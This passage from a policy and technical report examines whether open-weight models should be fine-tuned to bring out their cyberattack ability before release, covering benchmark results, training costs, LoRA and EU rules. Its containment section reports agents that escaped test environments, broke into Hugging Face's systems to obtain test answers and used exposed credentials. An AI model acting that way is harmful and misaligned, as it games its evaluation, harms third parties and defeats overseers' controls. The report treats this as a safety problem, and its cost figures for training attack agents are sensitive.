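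The team's other claim, first place among models of similar size, matters more for release decisions. Its 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came within eight points of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model roughly ten times as large. It also beat the 59.0% that Meta reported for Muse Spark 1.1, a score that was one reason Meta did not rule out a "high" cybersecurity rating for that model. The scaffolds differ, and CyberGym was only one of Meta's tests. Still, Meta's open model Muse Glimmer is about the same size as the Qwen model, and Meta inferred Glimmer's cybersecurity rating without training it further.

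The small model had most of its score before the team trained it. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, the best systems solved only about 20% of the tasks when CyberGym appeared in June 2025. A little over a year later, Qwen3.8 solved 54.51% as downloaded, and the team's training added 8.73 percentage points.

A better scaffold may add more than that. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS claims 95.02% for an agent built on GLM-5.3, while Li and colleagues measured 80.6% for the same model in a general-purpose coding tool. The figures come from different testers and may reflect different numbers of trials. If they are roughly comparable, the better scaffold added about 14 points.

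Depthfirst considers Level 1 saturated because some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a flaw's description, its patch and the checker. These mismatches affect comparisons between 90% and 95% much more than a rise from 54% to 63%.

All of the Feyospace scores come from the team itself, and no outside group appears to have tested the models. The team promises to release the training trajectories and the list of 200 sample tasks. Two days after publication, the Hugging Face page for *Feyospace-v1* (2026) linked to no models or datasets. Others could use the trajectories to look for overlap with CyberGym, but they would need the trained weights to confirm the scores.

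### Why OpenAI's supervised run gained so little

| | OpenAI's supervised training | Feyospace-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2025 | September 2026 |
| Starting model | gpt-oss-120b, already a heavily trained agent | Three Qwen models |
| Training tasks | Part of a set of 264 challenges | About 121,000 environments |
| Teacher | An internal precursor of o3 | Several later models, with some help from human experts |
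| Test | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | CyberGym and three public capture-the-flag suites |
| Gain | Four points at most | 6.7 to 41.5 points |

Feyospace had about 93,500 security environments, leaving out ordinary programming and counting the rebuilt exploit tasks only once. That is roughly 350 times as many as OpenAI's full set of challenges. A few hundred challenges was not unusual in 2025. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) trained Qwen3 models on 486 successful rollouts from 274 challenges.

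The Feyospace results give some support to OpenAI's explanation that gpt-oss had little left to gain. After training, the 35-billion-parameter model solved 46% of the CyberGym tasks it had previously failed, net of any it lost. The share was 30% for the 122-billion model and 19% for the 27-billion model, which was the strongest at the start. Three models of different sizes and generations can't establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with better agents having less to learn from such training. Even so, the strongest model gained 6.70 points on capture-the-flag challenges, more than OpenAI got from any of its additional methods.

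The tests also differ. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts, and its professional challenges were probably harder than many of those in the public suites. The Feyospace teachers were also a year newer. Wallace and colleagues found that having gpt-oss reword its teacher's solutions didn't help. If Li and colleagues are right about terse reasoning, this may be because the solutions left out steps that rewording wouldn't restore.

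The two efforts differ in too many ways to tell how much gpt-oss would have gained from the Feyospace data. Still, the comparison undermines any general conclusion that supervised training adds little to an open model's hacking ability. It also suggests that OpenAI's run fell short of the well-funded adversary it meant to simulate, since a seven-person team that complained about a lack of money collected far more data. The team did rely on 2026 models to build and check the environments, and OpenAI had nothing comparable in the summer of 2025. But attackers can still download gpt-oss, and they can now train it with help from those newer models.

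### XekRung, with a large company behind it

The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), published by Alibaba's security laboratory in April, describes an 8-billion-parameter security model trained from Qwen3-8B in three stages. The model was first trained on 5 billion tokens of security text, then trained to imitate about 300,000 worked examples, and finally trained through reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 120,000 prompts, 70% of them about security. During the last stage, the software skipped any task the model solved in fewer than 10% or more than 95% of its attempts.

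XekRung averages 81.04% on 15 security benchmarks, 9.03 points above Qwen3-8B and ahead of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has almost nine times as many parameters. XekRung's average on general benchmarks fell by less than one point.

These figures can't be compared with Feyospace's, because the 15 benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions and none requires the model to use a tool. Nearly a quarter of the average gain also comes from a single test of threat-intelligence knowledge. Qwen3-8B scored 37.64% on that test, while the slightly larger Qwen3-14B scored 64.60%, so the training may partly have fixed an unusual weakness in the smaller model.

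The report describes agentic reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges and simulated attacks, but it postpones agent benchmarks until a larger model is ready. Alibaba also ran into the shortage that Li and colleagues describe. Its report calls live rollouts in capture-the-flag environments practically infeasible for reinforcement learning because the environments are short-lived. To produce training examples, Alibaba had one model attempt a challenge while another, working from a published solution, imitated the terminal. A model trained this way learns from invented tool output, which may differ from what a real machine would return. OpenAI had run its 264 challenges in real containers, and Feyospace's seven people rebuilt 9,312 as working environments, so money alone evidently doesn't determine whether a developer gets good environments.

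### The missing test on gpt-oss

The most direct check on OpenAI's estimate would be a security agent that outsiders trained from gpt-oss after its release, but none of the projects compared here started from gpt-oss. Feyospace, CTF-Dojo and XekRung all used Qwen models, as DeepSWE did for coding. The XekRung report lists ten earlier security models and names the starting point of nine, all from the Llama, Mistral or Qwen families. Several of these models predate gpt-oss, and the list gives only representative examples, so someone may well have trained gpt-oss for security without being listed.

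An outsider who wanted to run the check could train gpt-oss-120b on the Feyospace trajectories once they are public. OpenAI hasn't published a list of its professional challenges, but it drew partly on New York University's public collection, the source of NYU CTF Bench, so that benchmark would be a reasonable substitute. OpenAI could easily contribute by running its own security-trained gpt-oss on CyberGym. A score close to the released model's would strengthen OpenAI's claim that the training added little, while a much higher score would mean that the professional challenges had failed to detect a real gain.

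## Tinker and outside testers' access to training infrastructure

An outside group could train gpt-oss-120b on security tasks without its own processors by using Tinker, the fine-tuning service that Thinking Machines launched in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* lists early users from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Tinker opened to all customers on December 12 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The largest model it offered that day was Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

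### Who does what

The customer writes the training loop as an ordinary program and runs it on a computer that doesn't need a graphics processor. The program calls a few functions, listed in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, and the company's processors do the heavy computation.

In agentic reinforcement learning, the program calls `sample` for each of the model's actions, while the containers and the scorer run on the customer's side. The program then passes the finished rollouts, their advantages and a loss function to `forward_backward`, which computes the gradient. `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the weights, and `save_state` saves the result so that the run can resume from there.

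Under this division of labor, evaluators write the formula themselves, so they can drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as DeepSWE's team and Cursor did. They can also add hints to the prompt, give credit for partial progress, or switch to another model by changing one name in the program.

Other companies offer similar services. Baseten sells hosted training whose functions have the same names as Tinker's. According to Together AI's *Client SDK Overview*, the client software for its training server is compatible with Tinker's. An evaluator could probably develop its training loop on Tinker and later run it, with modest changes, on a server inside a developer's data centre.

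### What a run costs on Tinker

Tinker charges by the token, with separate rates for text the model reads, text it writes and text it trains on. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) gives the training and writing rates that were to apply from July 17, 2026. Huynh's employer competes with Tinker by renting out processors, so it has a stake in his advice on when to use Tinker and when to rent. The table also estimates the cost of a run as long as DeepSWE's, about 102,000 rollouts.

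| Model | Training, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | Estimate for 102,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.74 | $0.84 | $15,000 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | $4.10 | $5.60 | $96,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $4.84 | $5.49 | $99,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion parameters | $5.48 | $6.23 | $112,000 |

The estimate assumes that a rollout lasts 50 turns and ends with 50,000 tokens, 20,000 of them written by the model. At each turn the model rereads everything so far, 25,000 tokens on average, which adds up to 1.25 million tokens. Tinker takes 80% off the price of text it has already processed. Huynh's table has no reading rate, so the estimate sets it at 40% of the writing rate, the ratio in LLM Reference's *Tinker* for the most expensive model listed there. For Kimi K2.6, one rollout then costs

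$0.24 (training) + $0.11 (writing) + $0.07 (first reading) + $0.55 (rereading) ≈ $0.97

More than half of that cost comes from rereading, so long rollouts cost far more than one would expect from their final length. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model costs about as much as Kimi K2.6 because Tinker sets prices by the number of parameters each token passes through, and the Qwen model uses all of its parameters for every token.

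Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of three, an attacker with $1 million could afford 20 runs of this length on gpt-oss-120b. Failed runs would use up part of that budget, but Tinker charges only for the tokens they used. For small models, renting a processor is cheaper than using Tinker. Huynh estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented processor costs about $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.40 on Tinker at the time.

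The service is less suitable for repeating an experiment later. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired every model from the original line-up, including Qwen3-32B, the base model for DeepSWE. The price of generating text with gpt-oss-120b was due to rise from $0.44 to $0.84. Evaluators who rely on a hosted model should therefore keep a copy of its starting weights where possible.

### Does LoRA get as far as full training?

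Tinker offers only LoRA, the cheaper method that makes it possible to train Muse Glimmer on a single processor. A language model's weights are mostly large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two thin matrices that the training adjusts and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The width of B and A is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 there are about 16.8 million original weights, while B and A at rank 32 contain

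32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144

or 1.6% as many. One copy of the original model can serve many customers at once, each with a different B and A, which is how Tinker keeps its prices down.

An evaluator has to know whether using LoRA instead of full training weakens the test. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, reports that LoRA reached the same peak performance as full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems. Independent checks matter because Thinking Machines sells LoRA training. Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, gives instructions for reproducing the result and puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of full training's.

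The company's explanation rests on how little reinforcement learning tells a model. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the rollout. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives

32 × 10,000 = 320,000 bits

The rank-1 version of LoRA had 3 million parameters to store the bits learned from training. If each rollout supplies at most one bit, DeepSWE's 102,000 rollouts supplied at most 102,000 bits, and a security run on a few hundred challenges would supply fewer.

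Supervised training supplies much more information, because the model can learn from every token of a recorded solution. The Feyospace team trained on 164,269 trajectories. If these averaged 20,000 tokens, they contained about 3.3 billion tokens, and even a tenth of a bit from each would total 330 million bits. At rank 32, LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 96 million parameters. The Feyospace models were larger, which would have given LoRA more capacity, but their data may still have been too much for it at that rank. Thinking Machines found that LoRA falls behind once the data exceed its capacity. It also accepts that LoRA does worse in training that resembles a model's original training, such as the first phase of Cursor's work on Composer.

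An evaluator can also make the candidate model look less capable than it is by using LoRA badly. In the company's experiments, LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full training, so a rate copied from a full run would train the model far too slowly. LoRA also did clearly worse when the researchers applied it only to the attention matrices, a common choice in earlier work. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full training.

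Other work finds differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning that a benchmark score can hide. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA forgets less overall but creates new, dominant directions in the weight matrices, which cause most of its forgetting. The researchers expect this forgetting to grow when someone fine-tunes a model several times in sequence. Release tests often do this, with anti-refusal training followed by capability training, so an evaluator should check general scores after each stage. kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA*, a practitioner's account of training in several environments, identifies the density of the learning signal as the main limit, much as Thinking Machines does.

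LoRA is probably good enough for a release test that uses reinforcement learning with pass/fail scores. However, the evidence comes from small models answering mathematics questions, and long tool-using rollouts on a trillion-parameter model could cause problems that would not have appeared in those experiments.

### Training Inkling without a service

Inkling's size is the main reason to use a hosted service. At full precision, each of its 975 billion parameters takes up two bytes, which accounts for nearly all of the 2 terabytes of graphics memory the model needs. Thinking Machines recommends 16 Nvidia H200 processors, or eight of the newer B300s, just to run it. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes and fits on eight H200s.

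Full training takes much more memory than running the model. The software usually stores each weight at four bytes, along with its gradient and two running averages that steer the updates. That makes 16 bytes per parameter:

16 × 975 billion ≈ 15.6 terabytes

Thinking Machines' rule of thumb is that full training needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. The table applies that rule to Inkling. It assumes a price of $5 per processor-hour because Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* offers the compressed version on eight H200s for $40 an hour. Renting the hardware without hosting might cost less.

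| Task | H200 processors | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Run the compressed version | 8 | $960 |
| Run the model at full precision | 16 | $1,920 |
| Train with LoRA while a second copy produces rollouts | About 32 | $3,800 |
| Train every weight while a second copy produces rollouts | About 176 | $21,000 |

A six-day run, the length of DeepSWE's final run, would cost about $23,000 with LoRA and $127,000 with full training. Both sums are modest for a government institute or a large company. It is harder to find 176 connected processors at short notice and people who can keep a training run going across them. A fault such as the stale weights that Applied Compute found while training Kimi K3 can spoil a run without stopping it. On Tinker, the provider handles hardware failures and distributed computation, so the evaluator's staff can spend their time on tasks and scorers, which proved demanding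 in the DeepSWE and Composer projects.

### Getting access before release

A tester can train a candidate model on the developer's own systems or through a hosted service. The tester can also receive the weights and train them on public supercomputers or on its own processors.

| Arrangement | Independence | Confidentiality | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's systems | The developer runs the software and can limit what the tester tries | The weights stay with the developer, which can also see the tester's tasks | No hardware to arrange, but the tester depends on the developer's staff |
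| Hosted service | The tester controls tasks, scoring and most settings, but the provider can cut off access | The provider can read the rollouts | Short, if the service already offers the model |
| Public supercomputer | High | The weights leave the developer | Long, unless the tester has a standing allocation |
| Tester's own or rented processors | Highest | The weights leave the developer | The tester must set up hardware and software |

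If METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang had worked inside OpenAI, they would have had the same training software that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, which no outside service could match in 2025. OpenAI might have objected that this would expose its methods. As a compromise, outside testers could choose the tasks and settings while the developer's staff launch the run and hand over the complete logs. The testers would still have to trust that the model they trained was the one the developer meant to release.

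Thinking Machines tried something close to the hosted arrangement with Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model it introduced on November 5, 2026. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once external safety testing and red-teaming were complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Until then, any paying customer could fine-tune the model on Tinker, and the company could still withhold the weights.

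A week is short, but it may be enough. In Applied Compute's trial, Kimi K3 completed 50 training steps in under a day, and at that pace DeepSWE's 200 steps would take about four days. A tester would need to have its environments ready beforehand, and the company gave outsiders no advance notice in that post. The model might also be hard to improve because the company had already trained it on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. OpenAI made a similar argument about gpt-oss.

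The company running a hosted service also learns a good deal about its customers. Thinking Machines presents this as a safety advantage, since it can monitor usage and revoke access. But an evaluator who trains a model to break into computers looks just like a customer with bad intentions. The evaluator would need an exemption, and would have to describe the test to the provider to get one. In this case the provider is also the model's developer. Thinking Machines has announced grants for safety researchers who use Tinker, and these could include such exemptions. Another company could host the candidate model instead, so that the developer learned the results but not the tasks.

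Tinker keeps the containers and the scorer on the tester's side, so the provider sees only text. That text includes every task the model attempts, even in the final evaluation, so a tester with secret security tasks would want a contract that covers it. Huynh notes that Tinker commits to not training on customers' data but had no public report in July 2026 from SOC 2, a common outside audit of a company's security controls.

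Giving testers the weights removes most of these limits and allows full training. The weights could leak, but the developer of an open-weight model intends to publish them anyway, perhaps within weeks. A leak does the most damage if the test goes badly and the developer decides not to publish. Few testers would have the weights at any one time, so the developer could mark each copy to trace a leak.

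Public computing programmes could supply the processors. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, part of the national AI Research Resource, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 processors with about 96 gigabytes of fast memory each. The 15.6 terabytes needed to train all of Inkling's weights would fit on about 163 of them, or 3% of the machine. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time contributed by government agencies and companies. Both programmes mainly serve academic projects that apply in advance, so a tester who applied only after a developer asked for a test would probably miss the release.

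The government institutes are better placed. When the UK government founded its institute in 2023, it said the institute would have access to the AI Research Resource. UK AISI also has some training experience, since Thinking Machines credits it, alongside EleutherAI and Anthropic, with work on filtering dangerous material out of training data. The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, not to the foundation that runs the computing pilot. More processors wouldn't have helped either institute train Kimi K3 before its release, because they had only Moonshot's hosted version. For that, Moonshot would have had to share the weights or offer the institutes a training service like Tinker.

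### AI agents that do the training

OpenAI assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, so an evaluator who imitates that attacker needs the same expertise. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the training work AI agents can do alone. Each agent gets a small language model that has had no fine-tuning, one H100 processor and ten hours to improve the model's performance on a given benchmark. The agent chooses the data, method and settings itself, with no starter code or human help.

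According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the final score is the average benchmark result across four starting models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the agent does 30% of what a human specialist would. If each combination of model and benchmark gets its own run, a full test takes 28 runs and up to 280 GPU-hours, or $560 at $2 per GPU-hour.

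The best scores rose quickly in 2026. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes the paper's figures of 9.9% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% for its Opus 4.6, released within about six months of each other. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* lists 37.1% for MiniMax M3, and AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* listed 36.6% for Kimi K3 on August 20. Each site has a score for only one model, so neither can show which agent leads, and different test conditions could easily explain the half-point gap between them.

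Kimi K3's weights are public, so an attacker can run both the agent that does the training and the model it trains. Clark expects that within two years an AI will be able to find an open-weight model and improve it for a chosen purpose without help.

The benchmark differs greatly from the runs in a release test. Its starting models have at most 4 billion parameters and have not been fine-tuned into assistants, so they are easy to improve. Several of its evaluations, including school mathematics and short programming problems, don't require a long sequence of actions. An agent that does well on them might still fail to notice that the containers in a cyber range are timing out.

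An evaluator could already give such an agent a copy of the candidate, a set of training tasks and a fixed budget, and let it try many settings while the staff work on the main run. If the agent produces the better model, the staff's run was too weak. The final test tasks have to stay out of the agent's reach, or it may train on them.

### Keeping trained agents contained

In 2026, AI agents at more than one laboratory reached real outside systems during tests and training runs, and laboratories paused some of their work while they tightened controls. The case most relevant to a release test comes from OpenAI (2026), which was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it never meant to release. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out and broke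 into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. They also used exposed credentials on a few other services.

OpenAI had set up its test much as an evaluator of an open-weight model would, with refusals and safeguards removed. Training, unlike testing alone, can also reinforce an escape. If an agent leaves its container to obtain a hidden string, an automatic scorer gives that rollout full marks, and the update makes everything in it more likely, including the escape. The software therefore has to check how the agent got its answer before giving a reward. A suspected escape should stop the whole run, because the agent could try again if only that rollout were discarded.

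The number of rollouts matters too. Suppose the chance of an escape is one in 100,000 for each rollout. Over a run as long as DeepSWE's, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^102,000 ≈ 64%

A container that has held through a few hundred test attempts may still fail during a training run, particularly as the agent inside gets better at hacking.

Anyone who trains such agents needs an environment with no outside connections, including those that staff leave open for installing software. The required programs should be installed before the run starts, and browsing tasks can use saved copies of web pages. Real passwords and the test answers should be kept on other machines. Someone with the authority to shut the run down must watch the rollouts as they happen and have a plan for warning outsiders if an agent reaches outside systems. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped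 the intrusion there.

These duties are especially hard for outside testers. With a service like Tinker, the provider runs the processors but the customer runs the containers, so a small team that has never owned a cluster is responsible for containing a hacking agent. The precautions also take time. OpenAI accepted slower research in order to have its new controls, but a tester with a week before the release date has little time to spare.

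The tester also needs to protect the trained weights. LoRA stores everything the training added in the small matrices B and A. For an 8-billion-parameter model at rank 32, these contain about 96 million numbers, which fit in a file of less than 200 megabytes that Tinker customers can download. Once the developer publishes the original weights, anyone who obtains this file can combine the two to get the dangerous version without doing any training. Before the release, the tester should delete the file or store it as carefully as the developer stored the unreleased model.

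## What the European Code of Practice asks of evaluators

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether anyone tests a model by training it before release, and how long that training lasts. The European Union's AI Act limits that freedom for the most capable models by requiring their developers to evaluate them and test them adversarially. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The part on testing, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), came out on July 10, 2025, less than four weeks before gpt-oss.

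The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code (signatories) must assess such models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

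### Fine-tuning is an example, not a minimum

Under Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation. The appendix lists methods after the words "such as": more computing at test time, better scaffolding and tools, fine-tuning, and prompt engineering. The glossary reserves "including" for lists that set a minimum, so fine-tuning is probably only an example. A company that gave its model a good scaffold but no fine-tuning could therefore argue that it had complied.

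The same appendix also requires signatories to match the elicitation capabilities of the misusers in their own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that can rent processors and train a downloaded model, the evaluator has to train the model too. It is hard to write a credible cyberattack scenario for an open-weight model without such a group. But signatories write the scenarios, and the Code requires only that they be appropriate in number and detail. A company whose scenarios include only a novice with a home computer would need to do little more than remove the model's refusals.

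The phrase "state of the art" could also lead to a training requirement. The drafters define it as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, and OpenAI's capability training of gpt-oss was at that forefront in August 2025. A regulator could argue that an open-weight release without such training now falls short. The developer could reply that OpenAI's cybersecurity run found almost no extra capability, though the Feyospace results have weakened that reply since 2025. Signatories may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk.

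None of these clauses gives an amount. Elsewhere, for the separate purpose of protecting unreleased weights from theft, the drafters described an attacker comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. OpenAI's imagined adversary had a similar budget. If the drafters had used the same definition in Appendix 3.2, evaluators would have had a budget to match.

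### Compute, staff, time and access

Evaluation teams must get enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough staff and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower scores. The Code gives no figure in GPU-hours and doesn't mention training in this passage. It suggests that qualified evaluators have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. A team could meet these qualifications even if no member had run reinforcement learning on a large model.

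The drafters give only one number, a minimum of 20 business days, which they consider appropriate for most risks and methods. That is 28 calendar days, enough for four runs as long as DeepSWE's final one, but the evaluator also has to design the tests, fix them and analyse the results in that time. An evaluator who had to build environments first would probably not finish. Even so, 20 business days is more than OpenAI allowed for acting on its reviewers' advice, and far more than the government institutes had with Kimi K3.

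Teams should also get the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant "if it exists", though this wording doesn't oblige a company to make one. Where appropriate, they should get access to gradients, but an evaluator who can read gradients without being able to apply them can't train the model.

| Provision | Training the candidate model | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods (Appendix 3.2) | Allowed; fine-tuning is an example | No figure |
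| Matching misusers (Appendix 3.2) | Required if the company's own scenario includes someone who would train the model | As much as that person could do; no figure |
| Tests of safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | Allowed; fine-tuning attacks are an example | Depends on how far the release decision relies on the safeguards |
| Compute, staff and time (Appendix 3.4) | Not mentioned | "Adequate"; 20 business days as a guide |
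| Versions with fewer safeguards (Appendix 3.4) | Not mentioned | Whatever version exists |
| Outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5) | Not mentioned | The same resources as Appendix 3.4 |

The reporting duties are firmer. Before release, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on how it elicited the model's capabilities and what resources its evaluators had, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A company would struggle to describe those resources without giving GPU-hours, which are missing from OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, but the public might still not see the figure.

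### When outsiders have to test

Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access, time and compute. One exception allows a signatory to go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

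The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The candidate must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, and must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 and Meta's inference from Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer are similar, but in both cases the reference model was closed and the candidate open. The Code lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of systemic risk, so an open-weight candidate should rarely qualify by comparison with a closed model.

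Comparing a model with another company's open model is also difficult, because the signatory must know enough about the reference model. It can be sure that it does only if it has everything needed for a full risk assessment, and downloading a rival's weights doesn't reveal the rival's training data or safety tests. Thinking Machines' argument that Inkling added little to existing open models would therefore probably not have excused a signatory from outside testing.

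Signatories also may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. If this rule covers training rollouts, it would partly solve the confidentiality problem of training a model on its developer's own service.

### Open weights under the Act

The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, these exemptions don't extend to models with systemic risk. A developer who releases such a model under an open licence must therefore still evaluate it, though the duty to protect the weights ends once the developer publishes them.

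Signatories must ensure that their safeguards withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking the release strategy into account. This is close to impossible for open-weight models, as Casper and colleagues point out. The developer then has to rely on the model not being capable enough to do serious harm, and only a test that brings out its full capability can support that claim.

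A signatory must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, for later gains in capability and for safeguards that users switch off. Instead of training its candidate model, a company can assume that outsiders will improve it and hold it back if it comes near the limit. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and without a training run the company has little basis for choosing one.

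Some of the best-known open models may fall below the threshold. At the one-third efficiency assumed earlier for Kimi K2, the original training of gpt-oss-120b comes to

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × ⅓ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

or a quarter of 10²⁵. Composer 2, counting both Kimi's original training and Cursor's, comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵. These are rough figures, and the legal definition depends on capability as well as compute. Still, they suggest that further training can carry a model across the line after its original developer has released it.

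### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Thinking Machines, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were not on the list in September 2026. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) also notes Meta's absence. Of the four releases compared earlier, only gpt-oss came from a signatory. The developers of the other three must still meet the AI Act's obligations if they apply, but can choose how to show that they comply.

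According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. gpt-oss was released three days too late to qualify.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first requests for information, sent in late August, included questions about independent external evaluations.

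In November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists that the Commission was analysing the companies' replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments. Regulators who want harder tests also have to deal with the accidents those tests can cause.

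No enforcement step made public by early December 2026 appears to depend on whether a developer trained its model as a test. Guidance could come from the taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs, or from a workshop on "embedded evaluations" announced in the European Commission's *Call for participants*. These evaluations are presumably tests by outsiders working inside a company.

### American guidance and state laws

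The US standards agency, NIST, drafted guidance called AI 800-1 on the misuse of powerful models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the first public draft covered only intentional misuse, and named fine-tuning as one way a malicious user could adapt a model to cause harm. GovAI, a research organisation, advised NIST to treat developers of open models differently and to recommend that developers validate their evaluations. The guidance is voluntary, so developers would not have to train the model even if it firmly advised them to.

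US state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, to summarise the results and the role of outside evaluators. It doesn't prescribe a method of elicitation, so a developer can comply whether or not it trains the model as part of the test. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes largely the same approach.

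### Should the training step be mandatory?

The case for a requirement starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues argue that tampering evaluations, which test what a model can do after outsiders modify it, are needed to judge the risk of releasing it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that without common standards, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Examples in an appendix may not be enough to prevent this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with Appendix 3.2 and found no mention of elicitation methods for Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 or GLM-4.6, the three open-weight models it covered.

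Under the present rules, the cost to small developers is a fairly weak objection, though it is the most common one. On the assumptions used above, training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 8.3 million H100-hours, or $17 million at $2 an hour. A run as long as DeepSWE's final one would add 0.1% to that cost, and a $1 million run about 6%. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the chapter wrote that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

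The objection would be stronger if lawmakers extended the rule to everyone who publishes weights, because a small team that fine-tunes someone else's model may spend less on the whole project than on the test. The chairs also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10²⁵ operations. The AI Office could ease the shortage of environments by providing small developers with a shared set of tasks, and signatories already recognise the value of sharing evaluation infrastructure.

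The lack of an agreed compute budget is a more serious problem. Requiring a minimum number of GPU-hours would not ensure a good test. DeepSWE's four failed runs probably used twice as much compute as the successful one, so they would have counted as the more thorough test. A developer could use the required compute on unsuitable tasks, see no improvement and release the model legally. GovAI's advice on validation suggests a better rule, under which the developer would choose the budget but have to show that its method can find gains when they exist.

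The rules hardly reach some developers. A Chinese company that sells little in Europe has less to fear from a fine. The Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, but people will keep the copies they have downloaded. If strict tests led signatories to hold back models while other developers published untested ones, attackers would start from those.

The AI Office, however, doesn't need a developer's cooperation to train a model whose weights are public. It could run the missing test itself in the weeks after release, too late to stop publication but early enough to warn defenders. It would need staff who can run such training, and in July 2025 the chairs were urging the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.
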